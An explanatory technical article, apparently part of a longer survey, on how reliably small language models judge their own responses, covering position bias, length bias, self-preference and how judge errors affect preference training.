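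The small models from 2024 could therefore improve a little on their own mathematics. The raw gap understates the abilities of strong models because they have few errors left to remove, so Song and colleagues also calculated the share of the missing accuracy that judging recovered on each question. With written marking, the average share was 9% to 16% for the 7B-to-9B models other than Llama 2, and 14% to 22% for models with 70 or 72 billion parameters.

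Llama 3 8B lost 3.6 points on these mathematics problems in Jiang and colleagues' tests but gained 2.7 to 4.1 in Song and colleagues' tests. Song and colleagues showed the model one or two responses at a time, which may be easier than judging the whole list. But Jiang and colleagues report that scoring answers separately made little difference in their tests, so this may not fully explain the different results.

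The gain also depended on the subject. On factual questions, every 7B-to-9B model had a gap between about −1 and +1 points. Judging a response doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only models of about 70 billion parameters gained much from judging, and Qwen2 7B had a gap of −0.07 points. Checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, but this helps only if the model can carry out the check.

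### Newer small models

Models have improved a good deal since 2024, but later tests suggest that they have not become better at judging their own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, using essentially the same measure as Song and colleagues. Models gained least when they judged their own answers and most when they judged an unrelated model's. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained a little from self-judging, while the stronger Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing.

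One possible reason is that the newer models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's responses and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. A model that misses an error in its first check may well miss it again when it judges the response. The evidence is only a correlation across four model families, so it doesn't establish the cause.

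Training a model on its own verdicts can still help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles where the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Training on its own verdicts raised the model's accuracy from 17.3% to 19.4%, while training on perfect verdicts raised it to 30.6%. Self-judging therefore achieved about 16% of the improvement that perfect verdicts did.

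Rejecting correct answers is an easily overlooked error, according to the same paper. On a hard problem, a model may write only one correct answer in several attempts. If the judge rejects it, the training data contains no correct answer to that problem.

Another experiment with Qwen2.5-7B suggests that solving and judging draw on much the same ability. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) tested how accurately the model judged solutions written by another 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 69.5% after it was trained to judge its own solutions, and to 68.8% after it was trained only to solve problems. A model that can't solve a problem is therefore likely to be a poor judge of its own attempts.

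Parameter count is a poor predictor of which models can judge their own responses. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's second look at its answer often predicted whether the answer was right better than the probability it had given the answer. On the same multiple-choice science questions, the second look was weak or harmful for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

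Models miss some errors because strong models make subtler mistakes, not because of a shared gap in knowledge. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested much larger models on difficult mathematics, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own responses. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so they may simply have been hard to spot.

### How much a wrong label costs

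Suppose that one response in every pair is better than the other by the same amount, d, and that the judge labels any pair correctly with probability p. The chosen response is then better by d with probability p and worse by d with probability 1 − p. On average it is better by:

p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

The factor 2p − 1 is the fraction of the training signal that remains. It also equals Cohen's kappa when the two labels are equally common.

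| Share of pairs labelled correctly | Remaining signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 57% | 0.14 |
| 64.5% (Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench) | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.90 |

At 57% accuracy, about seven pairs provide as much signal as one correctly labelled pair. This accuracy is realistic for a small self-judge, since Llama 3 8B agreed with GPT-4 on 56% of pairs of its own responses in an experiment covered under self-rewarding. Raising accuracy from 57% to 80% makes each pair provide more than four times as much signal.

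For DPO, the factor is exact only at the first update, when reversing a label exactly reverses its effect. DPO makes larger updates where the model's ordering of the responses differs from the label, so wrong labels cause larger updates in the wrong direction as the model gets better at ordering the responses.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where a mistake does the least harm. In one of Landesberg's tests, GPT-5 picked the better response in 66% of the closest pairs and 94% of those furthest apart. If half the pairs are close and the other half differ three times as much in quality, the average accuracy is 80%, but the remaining signal is 0.74 instead of the formula's 0.60. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces harmful mistakes for the same reason. This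 pairing helps less when all the responses are close in quality, as a small model's often are.

### Random errors cancel, but shared errors are learned

Wrong labels do more damage when they all favour the same bad habit than when they are random. Suppose 1,000 pairs could all teach the model the same habit, such as answering the question before adding background. If the judge is right 57% of the time and its errors are random, about 570 labels favour the better habit and 430 the worse one. The surplus of 140 moves the model toward the better habit. The chance that wrong labels outnumber right ones is below one in 100,000. With only 20 pairs, that chance would be about one in five, so a weak judge needs many pairs.

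Now suppose the judge is right on 570 pairs but learned a false claim that makes it wrong on the other 430. Its accuracy is still 57%, and the formula still gives a remaining signal of 0.14. But on those 430 pairs every label favours the false claim, so the errors don't cancel out, and training on them makes the model more likely to repeat it.

Song and colleagues observed something similar when they trained Qwen1.5 7B for several rounds on mathematics solutions that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own solutions, the number of questions it answered correctly at least once in many attempts fell over the rounds, even though a single attempt became more likely to succeed. The number also fell when the much larger Qwen1.5 72B was the judge, but not when the true answers were used as labels. The model probably settled on wrong answers that the judge accepted and stopped producing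 the rarer correct ones. Self-judging also soon stopped providing useful information, as the generation-verification gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds.

### What repeated votes can fix

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes random errors. If each vote is right with probability 0.57 and the votes are independent, the majority of 11 is right about 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 92%. The probability for an odd number of votes, n, is the sum over every majority:

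P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n votes are correct. If all 11 votes are always right or wrong together, the majority is no more accurate than a single vote, and accuracy stays at 57%.

Real judges are often closer to the second case. In Tiwari's study, repeated scores were nearly identical, and when Song and colleagues asked for 64 verdicts on each response, the larger Qwen1.5 models nearly always gave the same one. Even when scores vary, averaging them can help only a little. In one of Landesberg's tests, averaging five scores raised the judge's accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%.

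Votes are more useful when they come from methods that make different mistakes. Song and colleagues scored responses with Qwen2 7B in three ways, which had gaps of 4.7, 2.4 and 2.0 points on school mathematics. Keeping only the responses that passed all three raised the gap to 5.5 points. This is a modest gain for three times the judging, since every score came from the same model with the same knowledge.

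A judge from another model family is more independent. Lu and colleagues compared the three smallest instruction-trained models in each of four families and found that judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those they were judging. A developer with two unrelated 8-billion-parameter models could have each judge the other's responses at little extra cost, although this would no longer be self-judging.

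## Position bias

When a model compares two responses, their order can change its verdict. Small models are especially prone to this, and the problem is worst when the responses are close in quality, as they often are when a model judges its own.

### Measuring the effect of order

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which a judge's verdict changes when the two responses swap places. Researchers also show the judge every pair in both orders and measure how far the win rate of the response shown first is from 50%. These two numbers can be very different.

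Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses in both orders, never declares a tie, and flips on 19 pairs, choosing a different response when the order is reversed. On each of the other 81 pairs, the same response wins both times, so each slot wins once. If the judge picks the first slot both times on all 19 flipped pairs, the first slot wins 119 of the 200 comparisons, or 59.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points above 50%. If the flips favour the two slots about equally, the first slot wins about half the comparisons, even though the judge contradicts itself on 19 pairs.

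The table shows position bias and repeatability on MT-Bench for six of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested. A repeatability of 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Repeatability | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.125 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.047 |
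| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.057 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.004 |

Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest, at 0.002. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen 3 8B when the order of the responses was swapped, but some changes favored the first position and others the second, so they mostly cancelled out.

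Qwen 3 8B's published position bias of 0.192 is too high for the paper's definition, which is how far the first slot's win rate is from one half. Without ties, that distance can't exceed half the flip rate, or 0.095 for this judge. The published figures are probably the difference between the two slots' win rates, which is twice as large. This would explain why none of the 17 judges with both measurements has a position bias more than 0.006 above its flip rate. If so, one slot won about 60% of Qwen 3 8B's comparisons and the other about 40%. The figure has no sign, so it doesn't show which slot the judge favoured.

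Qwen 3 8B can have this bias and still repeat itself almost perfectly because the repeatability test reuses the same prompt, while swapping the responses creates a different one. The model almost always repeats its verdict when the order stays the same, but on the pairs that flip, its verdict for one order contradicts its verdict for the other. A developer who runs two judgments per pair will therefore learn more by swapping the order for the second, because repeating the first order would add almost nothing.

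### Separating position from preference

A flip shows that order mattered, but not by how much. Gondara and colleagues estimate this with a judge that answers on a five-step scale, from +2 (the first response is much better) through 0 (a tie) to −2 (the second is much better). Let q be the judge's preference for one particular response and b its lean towards the first slot. When that response moves from the first slot to the second, the preference changes sign but the lean does not:

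forward verdict = q + b

reversed verdict = −q + b

Half the sum of the two verdicts is therefore b, and half their difference is q.

Suppose the judge gives a score of 0 (a tie) when the response comes first and −2 (the response is much better) when it comes second. Then b = (0 − 2) / 2 = −1 and q = (0 + 2) / 2 = 1. The judge slightly prefers the response, but its bias towards the second slot cancels that preference in the first comparison and adds to it in the second.

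Gondara and colleagues ran 500 such pairs through Qwen3.5-9B and found an average b of −0.33, a third of a step towards the second slot. But when the judge compared a response with an exact copy of itself, it declared a tie in 99.6% of 4,000 cases. The bias is therefore either absent when the responses are identical or too weak to turn a tie into a preference. Position seems to matter when the responses differ but the judge has trouble weighing the differences.

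An exact copy is also easy to recognise, so the judge might not declare a tie between two different responses of equal quality. Not all judges pass this test. Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, declared a tie for only 42.3% of the copies and had an average lean of +0.89 towards the first slot.

### Position matters most when responses are close

Judges can show position bias when two answers are similar in quality but not identical. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, with some randomness, and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. The judges always declared a tie between identical answers. When the answers differed, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of questions, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. GPT-3.5 was judging its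 own responses, and it favoured whichever came first on half of the questions.

GPT-4 was much more consistent when the responses came from models of unequal ability. Swapping the order of the responses left its verdict unchanged in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of the same title by Thakur and colleagues), found this pattern in all 15 of their main judges. They measured the quality gap between two models by how far one model's win rate over the other was from one half. Verdicts were least consistent when the win rate was near one half and became more consistent towards either extreme. Response length made little difference. Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, because Shi and colleagues counted an inconsistent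 pair of verdicts as half a win for each model, so frequent inconsistency alone pulls the win rate towards one half. The results from Zheng and colleagues don't have this weakness, since they compare pairs of models directly.

Small judges were inconsistent in the same study. Qwen2.5-7B picked the same winner in both orders for 55% of MT-Bench pairs and 54% of pairs from DevBench, a set of software-design tasks. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 69% and 47%, though a quarter of its MT-Bench outputs were unusable. GPT-4's figures were 82% and 83%. The direction of the bias also varied, so no fixed correction would suit every small judge. Qwen2.5-7B favoured the first slot on both test sets, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured the second on DevBench. Qwen3.5-9B also leaned towards the second slot.

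Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the published test closest to self-judging by small models, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They collected six responses to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders, with ties allowed. Six different models wrote the responses in one set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the other. The table shows how often a judge's two verdicts on a pair were inconsistent, including changes between a win and a tie.

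| Judge | Responses from six models | Responses from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Human raters | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Every judge became much less consistent when one model had written all the responses. Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself on more than half of those pairs, Mistral 7B on 76.5% and Qwen2.5-7B on 81.5%. Choosing at random between the first response, the second and a tie would produce inconsistent verdicts on 67% of pairs, and random choice that favors neither position can't exceed that rate. Mistral and Qwen must therefore often have chosen a position regardless of which response was in it.

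For the judges below 67%, some of the inconsistency is random, because Feng and colleagues ran the models at their default temperature. The human figure also includes disagreement between people, since different raters judged the two orders. Human raters, too, were more than twice as inconsistent on the single-model set, which suggests that many of those pairs were close in quality.

The flip rate could be lower than these figures suggest when a small model judges its own responses, because those responses may differ more in quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a strong model whose six responses may all be good, while an 8-billion-parameter model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The judge would still have to detect that difference for the flip rate to fall.

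### Judging both orders

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree. Qwen 3 8B's results on JudgeBench allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Out of 100 pairs, it flips on about 37, so it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its accuracy of 64.5% then implies that it is right in both orders on about 46 pairs and wrong in both on about 17. (This assumes that its published accuracy, which comes from one order, is typical of both.)

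Keeping only the 63 stable pairs raises accuracy from 64.5% to about 73%. But the flipped pairs had added as many wrong labels as right ones, so correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by 29 after filtering. Filtering therefore makes the training data less noisy without adding information about which response is better. It also leaves in the 17 pairs that were consistently judged wrong.

Judging each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts doubles the number of judgments and shrinks the training set. At the inconsistency rate that Feng and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a developer who wanted 10,000 stable preference pairs would need at least 23,400 starting pairs and 46,800 judgments. With Qwen2.5-7B, the developer would need at least 54,000 pairs and 108,000 judgments. The numbers would be higher in practice because some of the stable verdicts are ties.

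Discarding pairs whose verdict flips when the responses swap places also changes which prompts remain. Zheng and colleagues found consistent verdicts on 86% of mathematics and coding comparisons, but on only 42% of writing comparisons and 36% of humanities comparisons. Filtering therefore removes more of the open-ended prompts for which self-judging is most attractive. The responses in a discarded pair are usually close in quality, so training on that pair would have improved the model little.

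#### Averaging instead of discarding

If the judge only picks a winner, averaging two conflicting verdicts gives a tie, and the pair drops out as before. If the judge uses a graded scale, the average can still show a preference. In the example above, the judge called the pair a tie in one order and strongly preferred one response in the other order. The average favors that response, so the pair can stay in the training data.

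Averaging removes the slot bias completely only if the lean is equally strong in both orders, which can fail near the ends of the scale. For example, with a preference of 2 and a lean of −1, the reversed verdict should be −3, but the scale stops at −2, so the estimated preference is 1.5 instead of 2.

Even a perfect correction for position leaves the judge's other errors. In the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, the judge's preference after removing position bias had a correlation of only 0.37 with the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two responses. GPT-4's scores are not human judgments, but the low correlation suggests that position bias was only one source of error.

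### Cheaper remedies

A developer can instead judge each pair once and assign the slots at random. This requires no extra model calls and keeps the judge's bias towards one slot from consistently helping the same kind of response. The individual labels are no more accurate, but their errors are more likely to cancel out over many pairs.

Presenting responses in a fixed order can skew which one the judge picks. Gondara and colleagues also ran a tournament that compared each pair of responses once, always with the earlier-listed response in the first slot. The last of four responses was therefore in the second slot for all three of its comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the same average lean as Qwen3.5-9B (−0.33), picked the last response for 44.6% of the prompts, compared with an expected 25%. If a developer always lists the model's default response first, such a lean would put that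 response at a disadvantage on every prompt.

Changes to the prompt help some judges. When Zheng and colleagues added three example judgments, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but GPT-3.5's bias moved from the first position to the second. The longer prompts also cost four times as much. Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of responses, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. A judge could also apply a poor rubric consistently, so this reduction doesn't show that its judgments became more accurate.

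### Scoring one response at a time

Pointwise scoring avoids position bias because the judge sees only one response at a time. It also takes fewer judgments than pairwise comparison, but it leaves more ties.

Switching to pointwise scoring can also change many of the labels. Feng and colleagues measured how often each judge's scores and direct comparisons gave the same result. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods agreed on 61.5% of pairs when different models had written the responses and 40.3% when one model had written them all. These figures don't show which method is more accurate, so a developer would need to check both against human labels before choosing one.

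The order in which a rubric lists the possible scores, such as whether 1 or 5 comes first, can also affect a judge's grades. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this form of position bias. Its balanced method rotates the list so that every score appears equally often in every position. On a five-point scale, this takes ten gradings per response. Four responses therefore take forty gradings, compared with twelve comparisons to judge every pair in both orders.

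Order also affects a meta-judge, which compares two judgments of the same response. This bias can grow during training (see the section on self-rewarding and meta-rewarding).

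## Length bias

Length bias is the part of a judge's preference for longer responses that their quality doesn't justify. A judge that picks longer responses isn't necessarily biased, since a longer response may answer more of the question. People often prefer the longer of two responses, sometimes for that reason. Researchers have no direct measure of quality, so they usually compare the judge's preferences with people's.

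### Comparing a judge with people

Mikhailov and colleagues measured how often each judge favoured the longer response in *PRIMEAPE*, then subtracted how often the annotators favoured it on the same pairs. They averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders of the responses to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. Across seven languages, the twelve judges favoured the longer response 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.2% for the annotators, and ten of the twelve favoured it more often than the annotators did.

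The table shows the difference between the judge and the annotators in percentage points. A positive number means the judge favoured longer responses more than the annotators did.

| Judge | Average | Overall quality | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.8 | +0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +6.4 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −5.9 | −7.4 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +3.5 |
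| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +10.2 | +9.5 | +14.6 | +12.3 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 | +8.4 | +4.3 | +15.0 | +9.6 | +12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +3.2 | −0.1 | +7.1 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| All twelve judges | +4.7 | +3.2 | +1.4 | +6.5 | +6.2 | +6.2 |

The two small judges look nearly unbiased on average because large differences in opposite directions offset each other. Llama 3.1 8B was 10.3 points above the annotators in English and 14.7 below them in Hindi, where the annotators favoured longer responses unusually often. Qwen2.5-7B was 5.0 points above in English and 11.2 below in Hindi. These figures exclude pairs without a readable verdict in both orders, which make up more than a third of each model's data.

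Subtracting the human rate also makes inaccurate judges look less biased toward longer responses than they are. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, and a judge agrees with them 80% of the time whichever response is longer. It picks the longer response in 48 of those 60 pairs and, by mistake, in 8 of the other 40. Its total is 56, so it scores −4 despite having no length bias. A judge that guessed at random would pick the longer response in 50 pairs on average and score −10.

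Both small judges performed close to chance when judging overall quality in English. They also often chose the response in the same position in both orders (Qwen2.5-7B in 49% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 42%), which counts as no preference for either length. Qwen2.5-7B could therefore have a real bias towards longer responses despite its result of −1.9.

### Separating length from position and chance

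Comparing accuracies avoids this problem. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) defines position bias and length bias as differences in how accurately a judge matches human preferences. Position bias is the judge's accuracy when the response people prefer comes first minus its accuracy when that response comes second. Length bias is the difference in accuracy between pairs in which people prefer the longer response and pairs in which they prefer the shorter one.

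The judge in the example above is right 80% of the time on both kinds of pair, so it correctly shows no length bias. A judge that is right on 90% of the first kind and 65% of the second has a gap of 25 points. Showing every pair in both orders prevents position bias from affecting the result, even if the longer response comes first more often in the test set.

Random changes in the verdict make any such gap look smaller. Wei and colleagues model them as a probability q that the judge's output is the opposite of its underlying choice, which gives:

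underlying accuracy = (observed accuracy − q) / (1 − 2q)

If q is 0.1, the judge with accuracies of 90% and 65% appears to have accuracies of 82% and 62%. The observed gap is 20 points, and the formula corrects it to 25. This correction would hardly matter for a judge that almost always repeats its verdict, such as Qwen 3 8B with the randomness turned off, but it could matter a lot at higher temperatures.

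Wei and colleagues also found that prompt wording greatly affected how well judges performed, so they define a judge as a model together with its prompt. A measurement of length bias for one prompt may not hold for another.

### A correlation close to zero

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. They calculated the correlation between each judge's verdicts on MT-Bench and the difference in length between the two responses. The correlation was 0.0011 for Qwen 3 8B, and the highest was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that length has become much less of a practical concern, but caution that they tested only one prompt and one measure.

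This measure doesn't subtract people's own preference for length, so it should overstate the bias if anything. Suppose the MT-Bench experts preferred the longer response in 60% of pairs, about the same rate as in *PRIMEAPE*. A judge with no length bias that agreed with them 81% of the time would pick the longer response in about 56% of pairs, and the correlation between its verdict and which response was longer would be about 0.12, a hundred times the figure for Qwen 3 8B. Using the exact difference in length would change this somewhat. Either the MT-Bench experts had almost no preference for length, or something in the calculation removed the effect.

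The correlations are also smaller than chance would normally produce. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically have a correlation of around 0.02, positive or negative, yet none of the 21 judges reached 0.011. This is less surprising than it would be for 21 separate samples, because they all judged the same pairs, but it still needs explaining.

One possible explanation is an error in combining the two orders. The calculation may have recorded which slot won but kept the original length difference after the responses swapped places. A judge that picked the same response both times would then contribute two results that cancelled out, and the correlation would be close to zero however much the judge favoured length. This is speculation, but Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, so others could check it.

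Qwen 3 8B's low correlation of 0.0011 isn't reassuring. Llama 3.3 70B, one of four judges in both studies, had the same correlation, but in *PRIMEAPE* it favoured longer responses 9.9 points more than people did. The studies used different responses, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. *PRIMEAPE* can't isolate the effect of length either, because longer responses also differ in content. Its comparison with people is still the better evidence, though it doesn't include Qwen 3 8B.

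### How a small bias grows in training

In *PRIMEAPE*, the bias depended on how much the responses differed in length. On overall quality, the judges' average preference for the longer response was 0.2 points below the annotators' when the lengths differed by less than 25%, and 9.1 points above the annotators' when one response was at least twice as long as the other. A model's responses to the same prompt are probably fairly similar in length, which should reduce the bias in self-judging.

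But those responses are often similar in quality, and a judge can then choose between them by length. When the annotators called a pair a tie but a judge still picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, averaged over the twelve judges. If 1,000 of a developer's preference pairs were ties of this kind, about 687 would favour the longer response and 313 the shorter. The surplus of 374 pairs would teach the model to write longer responses without improving their quality.

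The next round of training starts from a model that already writes longer responses. The judge compares these with one another rather than with a fixed target length, so it can keep favouring the longest. DPO limits how far the model can drift from a frozen copy of itself, but if each round uses a new copy of the latest model, the limit applies only within a round. An increase of 10% per round would make responses 46% longer after four rounds.

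When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on its own verdicts, the average length of its responses to the AlpacaEval prompts rose from 1,092 (presumably in characters, the benchmark's usual unit) to 1,552 after one round of self-judging and 2,552 after two. The responses grew even though they could earn the rubric's fifth point only if they contained nothing superfluous.

Over the same two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length may have contributed. Their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models, but people tend to prefer longer responses too, so the comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from better content.

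### Choosing shorter winners and longer losers

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a way to control length when building the preference pairs. It reports experiments with Llama 3 8B trained by ordinary self-rewarding and by meta-rewarding, which also trains the model to judge better (see the section on self-rewarding and meta-rewarding).

The rule treats responses with similar scores as equally good and uses length to decide between them. Smax and Smin are the highest and lowest scores among the responses to a prompt, and ρ (rho) sets how much of the range counts as similar. The chosen response is the shortest one with a score between (1 − ρ) × Smax + ρ × Smin and Smax. The rejected response is the longest one with a score between Smin and (1 − ρ) × Smin + ρ × Smax.

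Suppose seven responses have these scores and lengths:

| Response | Score | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.6 | 2,100 |
| C | 4.4 | 1,700 |
| D | 4.3 | 1,500 |
| E | 4.1 | 2,300 |
| F | 4.0 | 1,900 |
| G | 3.8 | 1,400 |

With ρ at 0, only the scores matter, so A is chosen over G, which is 1,200 characters shorter. With ρ at 0.4, the top band starts at 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 4.4 and the bottom band ends at 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 4.2. The shortest response in the top band is C and the longest in the bottom band is E, so C is chosen over E, which is 600 characters longer.

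The drawback is a smaller difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. The scores of A and G are one point apart, while those of C and E are only 0.3 apart, so the judge is more likely to have ranked C and E wrongly. The rule guarantees a score gap of at least (1 − 2ρ) × (Smax − Smin), which is 0.2 here. At ρ = 0.5 the bands meet, and above that they overlap, so the chosen response could have a lower score than the rejected one.

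### Length-controlled win rate

Testing this rule requires a measure that doesn't itself reward length. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's response to each of 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's response. Its ordinary win rate can rise just because the model's responses get longer.

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if both responses were equally long. Dubois and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, fit a regression that predicts the verdict from the model, the prompt and the difference in length, then recalculate the predictions with the length difference set to zero. This adjustment can remove some deserved credit when a response is longer because it contains more useful information.

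### What the length control achieved

The researchers tested different values of ρ in the fourth and last round of training. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | ρ in round 4 | Length in characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Before round 4 | 1,967 | 34.6% | 34.9% |
| Self-rewarding | 0 | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| Self-rewarding | 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
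| Self-rewarding | 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| Meta-rewarding | Before round 4 | 2,064 | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 0 | 2,212 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta-rewarding | 0.3 | 2,127 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta-rewarding | 0.35 | 2,067 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta-rewarding | 0.4 | 2,003 | 39.5% | 39.4% |

A higher ρ produced shorter responses with both methods. For self-rewarding, the settings rank in opposite orders on the two win rates. The ordinary win rate is highest with no length control, and the length-controlled win rate is highest at ρ = 0.3. The length-controlled win rates differ by only about one point, which could easily be chance with 805 prompts. The clearer result is that the model kept its quality while writing 12% less than without length control.

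Self-rewarding needed a ρ of 0.1 to end up with responses of about 2,000 characters, while meta-rewarding needed 0.4. At 0.3, responses became shorter during the round with self-rewarding but still became longer with meta-rewarding. The judge trained by meta-rewarding may have favoured length more strongly, or it may have distributed its scores differently. In either case, a developer has to adjust ρ while monitoring response length rather than copy it from another experiment.

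A simpler remedy, discarding every pair whose chosen response was longer than 2,500 characters, worked less well. It kept the average length at 1,982 but lowered self-rewarding's length-controlled win rate to 32.9%. Replacing the model's own first-round judgments with those of a larger external judge, the 34-billion-parameter reward model Starling-RM-34B, gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.6% instead of 27.9%. The researchers suggest that the reward model's own length bias may be the reason.

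Average response length stayed within 9% of the original model's 1,899 characters over all four rounds with both methods. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* credits the length control, but the settings in its appendix cast doubt on this for self-rewarding. That method used a ρ of 0 in the first three rounds, with only the 2,500-character filter in round one and no length control in rounds two and three. Its responses still averaged 1,940 and 1,967 characters after those two rounds.

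Self-judging doesn't always make responses much longer. Even without length control, the fourth round of training lengthened Llama 3 8B's responses by only 5% with self-rewarding and 7% with meta-rewarding. At 7% per round, responses would take about ten rounds to double in length. One possible reason is that Llama 3 8B started with responses of about 1,900 characters, while Yuan and colleagues' model started at 1,092 and may have had more to gain from writing more. The researchers also often kept a version of Llama 3 8B from early in a round, before training could change it much.

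## Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own responses higher than an independent reference does, beyond what their quality explains. A model that picks its own response over another model's doesn't necessarily show self-preference, because its response may be better. Self-preference is best known as a problem for chatbot rankings, where the judge may also be one of the models being ranked. When a model judges only its own responses, favoring its own text gives none of them an advantage over the others. But one likely cause of self-preference, a preference for text that the model finds predictable, could still change their order.

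### Allowing for quality

The simplest approach is to use questions with checkable answers. A judge that prefers its own correct response to another model's wrong one is justified, and a judge that prefers its own wrong response is not. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) concentrate on tasks of this kind, such as mathematics, in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*

Open-ended prompts have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, a different group, used a panel of three larger commercial and open models as the reference. The judge compares its own response with another model's in both orders, and the response with the higher average probability wins. The DBG score (difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is then:

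DBG = judge's win rate for its own responses − panel's win rate for the same responses

On 500 AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5-7B preferred its own response to Llama 3.1 8B's 59.7% of the time. Its DBG score, the judge's rate minus the panel's, was 7.6 points, which implies that the panel preferred Qwen's response 52.1% of the time. Llama preferred its own response in 54.0% of the same pairs and scored 6.1 points, which implies a panel rate of 47.9%. A judge that prefers its own responses more than half the time isn't necessarily biased, because its responses may be better. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own responses over Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, but the panel chose them 54.5% of the time, so the judge slightly underrated its own responses relative to the panel.

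The panel is an imperfect reference, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs. But the results for the two small judges don't depend on it. Their win rates for their own responses add up to 113.7%, when they would add up to 100% if both had applied the same standard. So both models chose their own response on at least 13.7% of the prompts. The sum doesn't show which model was wrong on those prompts, or whether they chose those responses because they had written them. Each model may instead have learned to value the kind of answer it learned to write, whoever the author is.

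### Bias or error in small judges

Chen and colleagues found much less self-preference in larger models. When they compared Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with Llama 3.1 70B, self-preference, measured by the DBG score, fell from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion. Models with more than 7 billion parameters had clearly lower scores than models with 7 billion or fewer. In a comparison between two base models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.6 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.4. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using larger models as judges.

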